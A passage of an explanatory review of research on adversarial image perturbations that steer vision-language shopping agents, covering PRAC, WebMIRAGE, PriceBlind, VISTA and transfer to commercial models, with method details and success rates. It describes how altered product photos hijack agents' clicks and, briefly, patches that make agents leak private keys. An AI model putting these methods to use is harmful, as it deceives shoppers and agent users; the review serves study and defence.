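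Altered images account for only part of this effect. With false histories alone, the target reached the top 20 for 26.7% of clothing users. Altering the images raised the figure to 41.7%, and altering the text as well raised it to 56.2%. Adjusting text and images together so that they supported the same false signal produced the full 71.7%. Guan and colleagues argue that when only one of the two is altered, the other limits the damage. In Cross-Modal Preference Steering, by contrast, altered text was nearly as effective without the image.

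The recommender in this experiment used image embeddings computed in advance, and the method as described alters those embeddings instead of the pixels of an uploaded photo. A real attacker would have to make a picture that produces the altered embeddings after the platform has resized and encoded it, and it is uncertain whether that is possible.

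## Can one altered image win the click whatever else is on the page?

Qian and Kang assumed the attacker could predict where the expensive item would appear on the screen. An ordinary seller can't, but two newer attacks work without that knowledge, at least on open models whose internals the attacker has studied. Both train the perturbation on many versions of a page instead of one. PRAC raised a product photo's average selection rate among five products from 20.7% to 83.7%. WebMIRAGE redirected the agent's click in 91.9% of the tasks its designers counted.

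### Why an attack tuned to one screenshot fails

A seller controls only one thumbnail. The shop decides where to show it and which rivals to put beside it, and the user decides what to ask for. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for "Apple" twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. The same picture appeared in a different place each time, with different products, banners and text around it. When the researchers tested earlier attacks on pages that varied this way, the success rates were close to zero.

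Moving the photo disrupts an attack in at least two ways. The encoder divides the screen image into patches on a fixed grid, so moving the photo by half a patch groups the altered pixels differently. The agent must also give a different answer for the attack to succeed, because a click on the same point of the screen would now promote another product.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an altered image for one position, where it worked in 11 of 12 trials. When they moved it to eight other positions around that point, it failed in all 12 trials at each. Seip and Hein similarly found that a standard attack lost about 80% of its success unless they trained it on several positions.

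An attacker can train the photo on many positions and rivals to make it work on more pages, but there is still only one small photo and a limit on how much its pixels can change. A change that helps in one position may hurt in another. Zhang and colleagues' attack, Chameleon, uses a language model to generate imitation web pages that show the altered photo in many settings. It optimises the photo both to make the model output a chosen action and to concentrate the model's attention on the photo. PRAC optimises only for attention, while WebMIRAGE optimises only for the action but updates it whenever the page changes.

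### Attracting attention instead of dictating an answer

PRAC stands for Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration. Seip and Hein reasoned that if one photo receives much more attention than its rivals, the model will probably choose that product, whatever coordinates it has to return. The attack therefore tries to increase this ratio:

R = attention on the target photo ÷ attention on the whole screenshot

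Suppose that while the model writes a word of its answer, half of its attention goes to the screenshot and half to the text it has received. If one lamp photo receives 3.2% of the total, then R, the photo's share of the attention on the screenshot, is 3.2/50, or 6.4%. If a perturbation raises the photo's share of the total to 10.6% and the screenshot still receives half, R becomes 21.2%. The rest of the screenshot, including the rival lamps, then receives 39.4% of the total instead of 46.8%.

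Those two values of R are averages Seip and Hein measured on four open models, before and after the attack. The photo covered 6.7% of the page, so before the attack it received attention roughly in proportion to its size. Afterwards it received more than three times as much.

A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and R differs from one head to the next. PRAC maximises the average of log R over the heads and words it considers, which favours perturbations that work across many of them. In a model with two heads, one perturbation might give the photo 40% of the first head's visual attention and 1% of the second's, while another gives it 20% of both. The plain averages are almost equal, at 20.5% and 20%. But averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 6.3% and 20%, so PRAC would score the second perturbation much higher. PRAC also leaves out heads that give the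 screenshot very little weight, since changing those would waste part of the budget.

The calculation needs a sample answer, because attention depends on what the model is writing. Seip and Hein let the model recommend a product, replaced the name of its choice with the target's, and had it continue from there. PRAC measures attention over this text but doesn't try to make the text more likely. During training, it averages the effect over every position in the grid and regularly replaces one of the rivals. At the end, it tests the best versions of the photo against rivals it has not used before and keeps the most successful.

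### Five products and eight lodgings

Seip and Hein altered 40 photos of clothes, shoes, watches and other fashion items, changing no colour value by more than about 8/255. The mock shop showed five products in a row. Each altered photo appeared in every position, among rivals that the attack had not used in training, and each agent worked under five different sets of instructions from its developer. For a second test, the researchers built an imitation of Airbnb with eight London lodgings in a grid, and altered the photos of ten listings. The table averages the results over the instructions:

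| Model | Products, clean | Products, PRAC | Lodgings, clean | Lodgings, PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 19.0% | 97.7% | 13.9% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 20.3% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 89.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 22.9% | 79.3% | 9.8% | 25.5% |
| EvoCUA | 20.8% | 69.1% | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| Average | 20.7% | 83.7% | 11.2% | 50.5% |

For comparison, Seip and Hein also trained photos to make the model write the sample answer, using the same variety of positions and rivals. This direct attack reached 61.1% in the shop and about 31% on the lodging site. Its weakness was clearest when Qwen3-VL had to return an action without written reasoning, where it reached only 32.5%, against 80.8% for PRAC. This is probably because the model no longer wrote the kind of text the photos were trained to produce.

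PRAC also overcame strong position biases. Kimi-VL's bias toward the first product had made an instruction printed on the photo ineffective, but the model chose the product altered by PRAC 98.9% of the time when it returned only an action. Four alternative phrasings of the user's request changed the results by about one percentage point at most, but all of them asked for a good item or the best one, and none set a condition such as a maximum price.

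The attention measurements fit the intended explanation. Seip and Hein ranked the five products by the attention they received. The product the model chose had an average rank between 1.4 and 2.2 on clean pages, depending on the model, and between 1.0 and 1.3 under attack. If attention and choice were unrelated, the average would be 3 (the paper gives 2.5, but the ranks 1 to 5 average 3). EvoCUA, whose choices followed attention least closely on clean pages, was also the hardest to steer, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

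The shop made it easy for a photo to win the click, because each product had only a name, a category and sizes beside its picture. Seip and Hein left out prices so that every product would be a valid choice and the agent could not simply pick the cheapest. The lodging site did show prices, ratings and room types. The average there was 50.5%, but it would be about 38% without Qwen3-VL, which was as easy to steer as in the shop. The lodging photos also covered less of the screen (4.9% instead of 6.7%), and there were more positions and competing listings. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the influence of the extra text.

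The attack generally helped a seller's photo more if the model already chose that photo often on clean pages. The exception was Kimi-VL, where the attack worked on nearly all of the photos. An attractive picture and a perturbation may therefore reinforce each other, though Seip and Hein did not test plausible edits.

Seip and Hein excluded trials in which the agent made no clear choice. These were rare for most models, but EvoCUA often kept scrolling to see more products. Under two sets of instructions, the researchers excluded 38% of its clean trials and 30% of those with altered photos. If every excluded trial had gone against the attack, PRAC's advantage with EvoCUA under those instructions would have disappeared, but in every other case it would still have been at least 27 points.

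The effect also weakened with a tighter budget and with a larger model. Halving the budget to 4/255 cut Qwen3-VL's selection rate by 34 to 50 points, depending on the instructions. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, four times the size of the main one, chose the altered product about 76% of the time, compared with 89% for the main one. Seip and Hein think longer training would close that gap, but they did not test this. The newer Qwen3.5 uses standard attention in only a quarter of its layers. Attacking just those layers still produced a selection rate of 66.6%, compared with about 24% on clean pages.

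### From the model's answer to the click

For an attack to work, the model must write the attacker's words and the agent's software must turn them into an action. Liu and colleagues measured how often each stage succeeded in 600 trials with five open models. The model wrote the attacker's words in 84.5% of trials, the software recognised the intended action in 47.0%, and the action had the intended effect on the computer in 20.3%. One model, UI-TARS-1.5, wrote the attacker's words in 100% of its trials, but none had the intended effect. Part of the drop came from the move to live pages, where the browser renders, crops and compresses the image differently.

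In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) used altered patches in desktop wallpapers and social media posts to make agents take harmful actions, such as sending private data to an attacker. These trials involved actions beyond shopping, such as copying a user's private key or stopping a service on the computer.

A click on a product is simpler than a typed command, but it can still go wrong. The label the attacker trained for may now belong to another lamp, or the model may name the attacker's lamp in its explanation but end with the wrong label.

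Han and colleagues designed WebMIRAGE around these two problems. The attacker identifies places on the page that serve the same purpose and have similar sizes, such as the cards in a grid of lamps. Software then rearranges the page repeatedly, moving the altered photo from card to card and filling the rest with other lamps. Each time, it rebuilds the list of candidates and looks up the photo's new label. If the photo moves from card 3 to card 5, the answer the attacker wants changes from "click 3" to "click 5". The perturbation therefore has to draw the agent to the photo itself, because no single label would be right on every page.

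The second step is to choose which words in the model's answer to target. A model might write two sentences about why a lamp suits the user before it gives the command. Han and colleagues analysed the agent's code to find which parts of the answer reach the browser, and trained the perturbation only on those. This shortened the target text from an average of 88 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 9.5.

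Targeting only the words that matter, instead of the full answer, raised the average success rate across four agent set-ups from 70.4% to 91.9%. Training also took less than a third as long, while training on the full answer had not settled by the time it reached its limit. An attacker who tries to control the whole explanation uses much of a small budget on words that the software discards.

### What WebMIRAGE achieved

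The main test covered 2,250 tasks, with 1,710 on 13 public websites and 540 on a simulated shop. The public sites included Amazon, Walmart, Airbnb and Care.com. Han and colleagues replaced one picture inside their own browser rather than uploading an altered photo to these sites, so no real customer saw it.

WebMIRAGE had an average success rate of 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the strongest of three rival attacks. When the altered item did not fit the request, the agent picked it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. The attack also worked when requests were reworded, though its success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.8% in a test with 30 rewrites of each request.

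The 17.4% probably understates what Chameleon can do. Chameleon originally aimed for a fixed command, such as opening a particular web address, which stays the same however the page changes. Han and colleagues replaced this with a click on one fixed label, which can point to the wrong product once the page is rearranged. Seip and Hein measured a selection rate of 31.1% for Chameleon, but they replaced its generated web pages with a simpler method of varying the page. They report that Chameleon originally allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the limit in the PRAC tests and twice the limit in the WebMIRAGE tests. Testing Chameleon under its original conditions might narrow the gap.

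The 91.9% also comes from page arrangements that the attack had used in training, although the users' requests were new. Han and colleagues tested new arrangements separately. These are the results for SeeAct, a research agent, averaged over five models:

| Type of site | Arrangements used in training | New arrangements | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
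| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 70.5% |

New arrangements reduced success by a few points. A stricter test used 420 retail tasks with four suitable products each. When all three rivals were new but the altered photo stayed in place, the attack succeeded in 91.4% of cases. The largest change in the photo's position cut the rate to 85.6% with familiar rivals and to 80.0% when the rivals varied too. The 80% rate is still high, and it is more realistic than 91.9% for a seller who can't control the page.

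The last column of the table shows how often the agent then completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider. The average over all 1,710 tasks was 86.9%, compared with 90.0% for the click alone. Han and colleagues examined the 265 runs in which the agent clicked the altered item but did not finish. Login requirements stopped 115 of them, pop-ups 84 and network errors 41. The agent strayed from the task without any outside obstacle in only 25. After clicking the altered item, the agent seldom corrected its mistake on later pages.

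### Small photos and small budgets

Home services had the lowest success rates. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the thumbnails on that site are smaller and users often ask for something a picture can't show, such as a babysitter with experience.

The attack succeeded less often when the altered picture was smaller. On controlled pages with four pictures, it succeeded in 97.4% of cases when the altered picture filled 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5%, and 62.8% at 2%. On a screenshot of 1,440 patches, those sizes correspond to about 144, 72 and 29 patches. The attacker has fewer pixels to alter in a smaller picture, just as a smaller picture limited the shift in the linear model's score. A shop could therefore make the attack harder by showing smaller thumbnails, but people would also find its products harder to see.

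The success rate also rises with the budget. On retail tasks, it averaged 73.2% at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. Most of WebMIRAGE's results use 16/255, twice what Seip and Hein allowed, so the two attacks' headline figures are not directly comparable.

The two studies also count success differently, since only PRAC's 83.7% includes trials in which the agent would have chosen the product anyway. On clean pages, the agent chose the product in 20.7% of trials. If it still chose the product in all of those trials under attack, PRAC changed its choice in about 79% of the rest (63 of 79.3 percentage points), which is close to WebMIRAGE's 73.2% at the same budget. The studies used different models and pages, so these figures don't show which attack is stronger.

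### What the attacker has to know

In both attacks, the attacker needs white-box access to prepare the image. PRAC needs the model's attention weights, and WebMIRAGE needs the agent's code as well as the model, so an attacker can't use either method directly on ChatGPT or Claude. Images that Seip and Hein optimised on three open models had almost no effect on two small commercial ones.

The models are also small or old. Seip and Hein mostly used models with about 8 billion parameters, though some were recent and trained to operate computers. Han and colleagues used older families, including LLaVA 1.5, Phi-3 Vision and Qwen2-VL. Neither study tested a white-box attack on a model as capable as the leading agents of late 2026, so the results don't show how well such a model would resist an attacker who had access to its internals.

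WebMIRAGE applies only to agents that choose from labelled candidates. Han and colleagues left out agents that click by coordinates, which is how the developer tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly work. PRAC is less restricted, because it doesn't depend on the form of the agent's answer.

A real marketplace might also compress a seller's photo on upload, which can weaken both attacks. Han and colleagues swapped the picture in their own browser, and Seip and Hein used a mock shop, so their photos skipped this step.

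Han and colleagues also selected their tasks. They included only those that the agent had completed on the clean page by choosing an item other than the target. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 shopping tasks on the clean page and picks the target in 12 of those. The study would count the other 48, and a success rate of 91.9% would mean about 44 redirected clicks. It would have no result for the 40 failed tasks, so the 91.9% is not the share of all shopping tasks that an attacker could redirect.

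## Do these attacks work on commercial models whose internals are secret?

Pixel attacks prepared on open models can make some commercial models misdescribe a photo more than half the time. Their effect on what those models choose is smaller and less consistent. It was large in a simple test with two products and close to zero in a fuller test with five. Agents built on open models are much more vulnerable, because an attacker can download the same model or a close relative.

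### What the tests found

In each of these tests, the attacker optimised an image on open models and then showed it to a model not used in the optimisation. The results depend heavily on the task that model had to perform with the image.

VISTA, the most recent attack, is designed to make a model describe a different scene from the one in the photo. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those models beforehand. With queries, the maximum rose only to 97%. The other tests in the table use attacks from the last two sections.

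| Study | Model tested | Task | Candidates | What the attacker could inspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Kang | GPT-4o | Click the cheapest item | 2 | Two open VLMs | 41% (clean 2%) |
| Qian and Kang | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Click the cheapest item | 2 | Two open VLMs | 39% (clean 2%) |
| Qian and Kang | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Click the cheapest item | 2 | Two open VLMs | 35% (clean 2%) |
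| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Choose a product | 8 | 19 open image encoders | 18.8% (clean 11.8%) |
| Seip and Hein | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Choose a product | 5 | Three open VLMs | 24.6% (clean 22.2%) |
| Seip and Hein | GPT-5.4-nano | Choose a product | 5 | Three open VLMs | 18.3% (clean 21.8%) |
| Han and colleagues | Open models of the same family | Click an item | Varies | One open VLM | 81.2% to 93.5% |
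| Han and colleagues | Open models of other families | Click an item | Varies | One open VLM | 4.5% to 23.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Describe a photo | None | 19 open image encoders | 65.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Describe a photo | None | 19 open image encoders | 62.5% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Describe a photo | None | Several open encoders and VLMs | Up to 93% |

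The figures for Seip and Hein's test are averages over five sets of developer instructions. The figures for WebMIRAGE, the attack by Han and colleagues, have no baseline for unaltered pages because the researchers counted only tasks in which the agent chose something other than the attacker's target on the unaltered page.

All the commercial models in the table now have successors, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic's recent models resist injected instructions much better than its older ones, but this doesn't show that they resist perturbations, which contain no instruction to ignore.

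### Misreading a photo and choosing it

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, image perturbations changed GPT-4.1's descriptions far more often than its choices. Assuming GPT-4.1 still chose the item whenever it would have done so without the perturbation, the perturbation changed its choice in about 8% of the remaining trials.

A description test is easier for the attacker than a shopping results page. The model receives one picture, so the perturbation covers all of the visual input, and the attack succeeds once the model names the wrong object. On a results page, the same photo is one of eight, and the model can also compare titles and prices. The attacker also has no definite appearance to aim for with "best lamp", as there is with "orange". Results varied even among objects, with GPT-4.1 confusing cats and dogs in 95% of cases but bicycles and motorcycles in only 45%.

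Misreading a photo could still matter when the user's request specifies a visible feature. If a user asks for a white lamp, for example, a seller might try to make the agent see a black lamp as white. The image-only test by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to this, but a test in which the altered item clearly didn't match the user's request would be more informative.

### Why did PriceBlind transfer when PRAC did not?

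PriceBlind, Qian and Kang's attack, made three commercial models click the expensive item 35% to 41% of the time, up from 2%. Its pixel changes, which a shopper would probably miss, had about twice the effect of the visible "Best Deal" label. PRAC, Seip and Hein's attack, had almost no effect on two other commercial models.

The attacker's task was easier in PriceBlind than in PRAC. PriceBlind's attacker knew where the item would appear and had only one rival item to beat, while PRAC's image had to beat four unfamiliar ones from any position.

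PriceBlind may not have steered the commercial models at all. All three rates are below the 50% that random clicking would produce, so the perturbation may have disrupted the price comparison without making the expensive item more attractive. The buyer would lose money either way, but on a page with many rivals, disruption would help a seller much less than steering would.

Adding a third item could help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a page shows one cheap lamp and two equally expensive ones, and only one of the expensive lamps has an altered photo. A confused model would mistakenly choose each expensive lamp about equally often, while a model steered by the attack would mostly choose the one with the altered photo.

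Much of PriceBlind's effect on commercial models may also have little to do with prices. On the same scenarios, a general-purpose attack called X-Transfer reached 36% on GPT-4o and 32% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, while PriceBlind reached 41% and 39%. With 200 scenarios, differences of that size could be due to chance.

The two studies also tested different kinds of model. The models in the PriceBlind test date from 2024, while GPT-5.4-nano is much newer. Age alone is a poor explanation for PRAC's failure, because VISTA worked on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Seip and Hein chose small commercial models because they had optimised their images on small open ones, although the companies do not disclose the sizes of their models. How PRAC would affect a large commercial model is therefore unknown.

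### What makes a perturbation transfer?

The linear model described earlier roughly shows why transfer depends on how similar two models are. In that example, an attacker who knew every weight could shift the score by 4.7. Suppose instead that the attacker has only an open model's weights, a commercial model makes the choice, and all the weights are the same size. Each change then helps the attack if the two models' weights have the same sign and otherwise hurts it.

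If 95% of the signs match, the perturbation keeps 90% of its effect, a shift of 4.2. That would still raise a lamp's chance of being chosen over an equally attractive rival from 50% to about 99%. If 60% match, it keeps only 20%, a shift of 0.9, and the chance rises to about 72%. If half match, the gains and losses cancel out.

WebMIRAGE found a similar pattern. Images optimised on one model worked in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases on its close relatives, such as the next version of Phi-3 Vision or other models in the MiniCPM family. Han and colleagues explain that such models largely share their image encoders and image-preparation software. Images optimised on Phi-3 Vision worked in 88.3% of cases on its successor, but in only 4.5% on LLaVA 1.5, which belongs to another family.

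The perturbations made the attacker's command more likely even across model families. Han and colleagues measured this with the negative log-likelihood, which falls as a command becomes more probable. It fell by 32% to 70% in every pair of unrelated models. The image that worked on LLaVA 1.5 in only 4.5% of cases still lowered it from 1.287 to 0.880, though this was usually not enough to change the click. If these figures are averages per token, like the attack's training objective, the typical probability of each token rose from about 28% to 41%.

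Attackers can improve transfer by optimising an image on several models at once. An image optimised on one model may exploit details that no other model shares, while averaging over several models favours changes that work on all of them. When Qian and Kang used only one open model, PriceBlind's success rate was 13% on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a second open model roughly tripled or quadrupled these rates. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer was less effective on commercial models because they differ more from the open stand-ins. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore combined several open models with random variations of the input.

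VISTA also searches for the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared ten image encoders and found that they focused on different areas of the same photo, so an attacker who relies on one encoder may alter areas that another barely uses. VISTA covers parts of the photo and has a separate open model describe the rest. If covering an area changes the description a lot, the attack uses more of its perturbation budget there. The altered photos stayed above 30 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity, meaning that pixel values typically changed by less than about 8 steps out of 255.

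PRAC had almost no effect on commercial models, even when Seip and Hein optimised one image on three open VLMs with three times the usual number of steps. They point out that the attack manipulates attention inside the language model, which an attacker cannot target when the model's design is unknown. The attacks that transferred better aim at least partly at the image encoder, where different companies' models may have more in common, though this is an inference because the companies do not publish their encoders.

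Transfer is uneven even among open encoders. In a preliminary test, PriceBlind's success rate was 82% on a CLIP encoder and between 39% and 52% on three others. The page had only two items, so those lower rates could again reflect confusion. An attack prepared on other models may not work on a model with open weights either. Pixtral Large, which anyone can download, was the hardest of the four models for Jiang and colleagues to attack successfully.

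### Agents built on open models

Companies often fine-tune open models, meaning they train them further for their own purposes. Seip and Hein name Browser Use and Yutori among the developers of models fine-tuned to operate web pages. Even if a company keeps its fine-tuned version secret, an attacker can download the original model and use it to optimise an image.

Seip and Hein tested this with four fine-tuned models. They optimised the images on the original models only, and the clean selection rates were all between 19.7% and 22.2%:

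| Fine-tuned model | Original model | PRAC, with reasoning | PRAC, action only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| SEA-LION-VL | Qwen3-VL | 94.0% | 82.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Qwen3-VL | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM | GLM-4.6V | 79.2% | 80.7% |

Three of the four fine-tuned models were about as easy to steer as the models they came from. Cosmos-Reason2 was much harder to steer, but PRAC still raised its selection rate well above the baseline. Cosmos-Reason2 also followed text printed on a photo less often than the original model did, so its further training may have changed how it chooses products in general. Developers can't count on fine-tuning to remove the weakness, so they would have to test the finished model.

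The attacker doesn't need to know which model a shopper's agent uses, because one uploaded photo could affect agents from several developers. Seip and Hein optimised one image on three models at once. It was 5 to 24 points less effective than images made for each model separately, but it still raised Qwen3-VL's selection rate to between 74% and 89%. The rate reached about 75% with Kimi-VL and 62% to 66% with GLM-4.6V-FDM, which was not used in the optimisation.

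Secrecy gives a commercial model some protection only if the model is not closely related to a public one. Seip and Hein say that a large and growing number of computer-use agents run on models from the Qwen3-VL family, though they give no count. Users may be unable to tell whether an agent sold under a company's own name runs on one of these models.

### What happened when rivals re-ran published attacks

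Some published attacks have done poorly in other researchers' tests, even on open models. In Seip and Hein's mock shop, agents chose a product in 17.6% of trials on average when TRAP had altered its photo, and in 20.7% when the photo was clean. The drop was largest for Qwen3-VL when it reasoned before choosing, from about 20% to 12%. Seip and Hein say that TRAP's pictures often looked unnatural, which may have made the agents less likely to choose those products.

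The 17.6% contradicts TRAP's claimed 100% less than it seems, because TRAP counted a picture as a success if the model chose it in more than a quarter of trials. TRAP's original test also joined four pictures into one strip, while the mock shop showed real products on a full page. Seip and Hein add that TRAP's rival pictures came from a shared description, so all the candidates had similar content.

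Seip and Hein used a stricter stopping rule, continuing the search until a picture beat the chance rate by 20 percentage points, whereas the original stopped at the chance rate. But they report a learning rate of 0.05, ten times the value in the paper by Kang and colleagues. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment, and larger adjustments might have made the pictures look less natural, so the re-run may understate what TRAP can do.

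Zhang and colleagues describe Chameleon as substantially better than earlier methods on four open agents and imitations of six websites, but it performed much worse in the two later papers. Its selection rate was 31.1% in the mock shop, and its success rate was about 17% in the WebMIRAGE tests. These results are closer than they look because the studies counted success differently. If the agents in the mock shop still chose the product whenever they would have chosen it without the attack, Chameleon changed their choice in about 13% of the remaining trials.

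Han and colleagues tested Chameleon on two of the models from its original evaluation, LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL, so newer models can't explain the result in the WebMIRAGE tests. The fixed label and halved perturbation budget they gave the attack are more likely causes.

In the mock shop, the way Seip and Hein trained the images probably also affected the results. Their direct attack on the model's answer, which lacks Chameleon's extra term for attention, reached almost twice Chameleon's rate. They trained the direct attack with the same improvements as PRAC, including a first phase with the photo in one position and only gradual changes to the rival products. Chameleon's training changed the position and the rivals at every step. Seip and Hein say this gave it no consistent signal to learn from, so its low score may be due more to the training schedule than to the underlying idea.

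The results are more consistent for AgentAttack, an older method that moves a photo's CLIP embedding towards a flattering phrase. It scored 19.7% in the mock shop, just below the clean baseline. In the image-only test by Jiang and colleagues, it raised GPT-4.1's selection rate from 7.1% to 8.2% and left Qwen-2.5-VL's unchanged. Han and colleagues adapted it to their own task and measured success rates of 8.9% to 15.6%.

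Seip and Hein conclude that CLIP embeddings do not transfer to the models they tested. Jiang and colleagues got stronger results, which suggests that the method matters too. They used 19 encoders, while AgentAttack used four, and they optimised many crops of each photo at full resolution.

All these re-runs come from researchers presenting an attack of their own. They had good reason to adapt older attacks to a common task, but they knew their own method best and had more incentive to tune it. A fairer comparison would first reproduce each attack's published result under the original conditions, then change the task, the model and the perturbation budget one at a time.

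### What a seller can do without a stand-in model

A seller can make plausible edits to a photo without access to any model's internals, which avoids the problem of transferring an attack from one model to another. In tests by Cherep and colleagues, such edits shifted the choices of nine VLMs, seven of them commercial. How large the effect is on a full results page is still unknown, but the evidence that a photo can change a commercial model's choice is stronger for visible edits than for invisible noise.

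Seip and Hein point out that a seller who does use noise can make several versions of an image, test them and upload the best one. Their figures for commercial models are averages over many products, which could hide a few images that work well. If one altered photo in 20 worked on a particular commercial model, a seller who made 50 independent versions would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one that worked. PriceBlind takes about 45 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, so making 50 versions would take less than 40 minutes, plus the time needed to show each one to the model enough times to measure its effect.

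## Are people swayed by the same images, and would they notice the changes?

People also prefer the edited photos, by about the same margin as the models do. People and models differ more in how they respond to position, price and printed text. Perturbations affect people far less than they affect models, but many of the researchers who call them imperceptible have not tested whether people notice them.

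### People chose the edited photos too

Cherep and colleagues ran three smaller experiments with 154 people, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the first, 64 people each made 30 choices between two pictures. As in the tests on models, the pictures were a mix of originals, single edits and optimised photos. These are the selection rates, averaged over products, houses, hotels and job candidates:

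| Search method | Original | Single edit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTG | 30.1% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| VFD | 29.9% | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| CVPO | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

With CVPO, the gap between originals and optimised photos was 37 percentage points for people and between 35 and 51 for the nine models. People responded about as strongly as the two Claude models and slightly more than GPT-5.2. The comparison may understate people's response because the human analysis counted every judgment, including careless answers that pull the rates towards 50%, whereas the model analysis left out inconsistent ones.

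The effect was largest for job candidates. Depending on the method, people chose the original portraits 14% to 19% of the time and the optimised ones 68% to 73%. The effect was smallest for products, where people chose the original photos 35% to 42% of the time and the optimised ones 48% to 60%, and the difference was not significant with VTG. The product edits come closest to changing presentation alone, so people probably respond to presentation less strongly than the overall averages suggest.

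Even so, these results suggest that agents' tastes are similar to people's. People also like houses at dusk and smiling candidates in suits. A likely reason is that the models and the image editor that made the photos "more appealing" both learned from pictures and descriptions made by people.

### What the small sample leaves open

In the second experiment, 50 people each made 32 choices between the final photos from the three search methods. They chose CVPO's photos 52% of the time, VTG's 51% and VFD's 48%, and none of the differences was significant. The nine models chose VTG's photos in only 13% to 31% of such comparisons.

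Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that their human studies were too small to detect small differences between the methods. But a gap as large as the one found with the models would very probably have shown up in 1,600 judgments. VTG's photos apparently don't fare as badly with people as they do with the models.

VFD and CVPO kept photos that Gemini 3 Flash preferred, so their later rounds may have selected for details that matter to models but not to people. The first experiment only partly supports this. With people, the extra rounds gained nothing over a single edit for VTG, 7.5 points for CVPO (just short of significance, p = 0.057), and a significant 13 points for VFD.

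Similar averages also don't show that people and models choose the same photos. If a person and a model each picked the edited lamp in 70 of 100 pairs, but their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on only about 58 pairs. To test whether they make the same choices, a study would need to compare their answers pair by pair. It would also need more people, since the first experiment had only about 160 judgments for each combination of task and method. The participants were also not spending their own money.

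### Do models shop like real households?

*Seeing Like a Shopper*, the study that separated labels from positions on a shelf, also compares VLMs with records of people's real purchases, mainly from a panel of 801 US households. For two groups of 150 households, the researchers gave a VLM a description of each household and a summary of its purchases over 39 weeks. The model used pictures of the store directory and the shelves to plan a trip through a simulated shop. At each shelf, it named the product the shopper would notice first and rated the shopper's interest. A fixed rule turned that rating into a chance of purchase.

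The researchers then compared these baskets with the household's purchases over the next 14 weeks. On average, a category in the simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of the household's real trips. For a basket from one of the household's earlier trips, the figure was 28.8%.

In a harder test, the model received only the average purchase rates of the household's age group and a written description of its income, children and size. The differences it produced between demographic groups correlated with the real differences at 0.30 in one panel and 0.25 in the other. A regression trained on 383 other households reached 0.13. Even the correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

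Some individual effects in the simulation closely matched those in real shops. Real Taiwanese customers who lived far from a store bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby, and the simulated customers bought 1.30 times as many. A sign reading "SPECIAL" multiplied simulated purchases by 1.40, compared with 1.37 to 1.54 for displays in real US shops.

The basket result is weak evidence about pictures, though, because the researchers had told the model what each household usually bought, and it did about as well when they described the shop in text. Two of the paper's three authors work for a company called Intellicia, and the third developed the simulated shop, so they may have an interest in showing that simulated shoppers are realistic.

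The shelf tests found clearer differences between models and people. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top roughly doubled or tripled the odds that a model would choose it, but multiplied its share of choices by only about 1.1 among people looking at photographs of shelves. People favoured the centre of the shelf over the sides by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, while the models showed no clear preference for the centre.

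The models read the price tags almost perfectly but responded measurably to price only when the prompt described a shopper on a budget. With that prompt, a 1% price rise cut their purchases by 2.3% to 5.6%. Across published studies of real shoppers, the same rise cuts a brand's sales by about 2.6% on average. In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, models usually did pick the cheapest of several identical listings, so they may neglect price mainly when the products differ. If a user doesn't mention money, an agent could therefore give more weight to appearance than the user would.

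### Models are easier to impress

Another way to compare people and models is to ask both whether a picture is persuasive. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, used images paired with messages, such as advice to remove unnecessary electronic devices. Earlier participants had rated how persuasively each image supported its message, from 0 to 10. Park and Kim kept 562 pairs on which four raters clearly agreed, meaning that all four scored the image 0 to 2 or all four scored it 8 to 10.

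GPT-5 classified 69.6% of the pairs correctly. Its published error rates imply that it recognised 176 of the 178 persuasive images but also called 169 of the 384 unpersuasive ones persuasive. Answering "unpersuasive" for every pair would have scored 68.3%. The other three models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL) scored between 55% and 64%, all below that. Asking the models to reason step by step improved Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy but reduced Gemma 3's.

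If a model overrates all five lamps on a page equally, their order stays the same, so its purchase may not change. Giving the wrong weight to particular features is more serious, because it can change which lamp ranks first.

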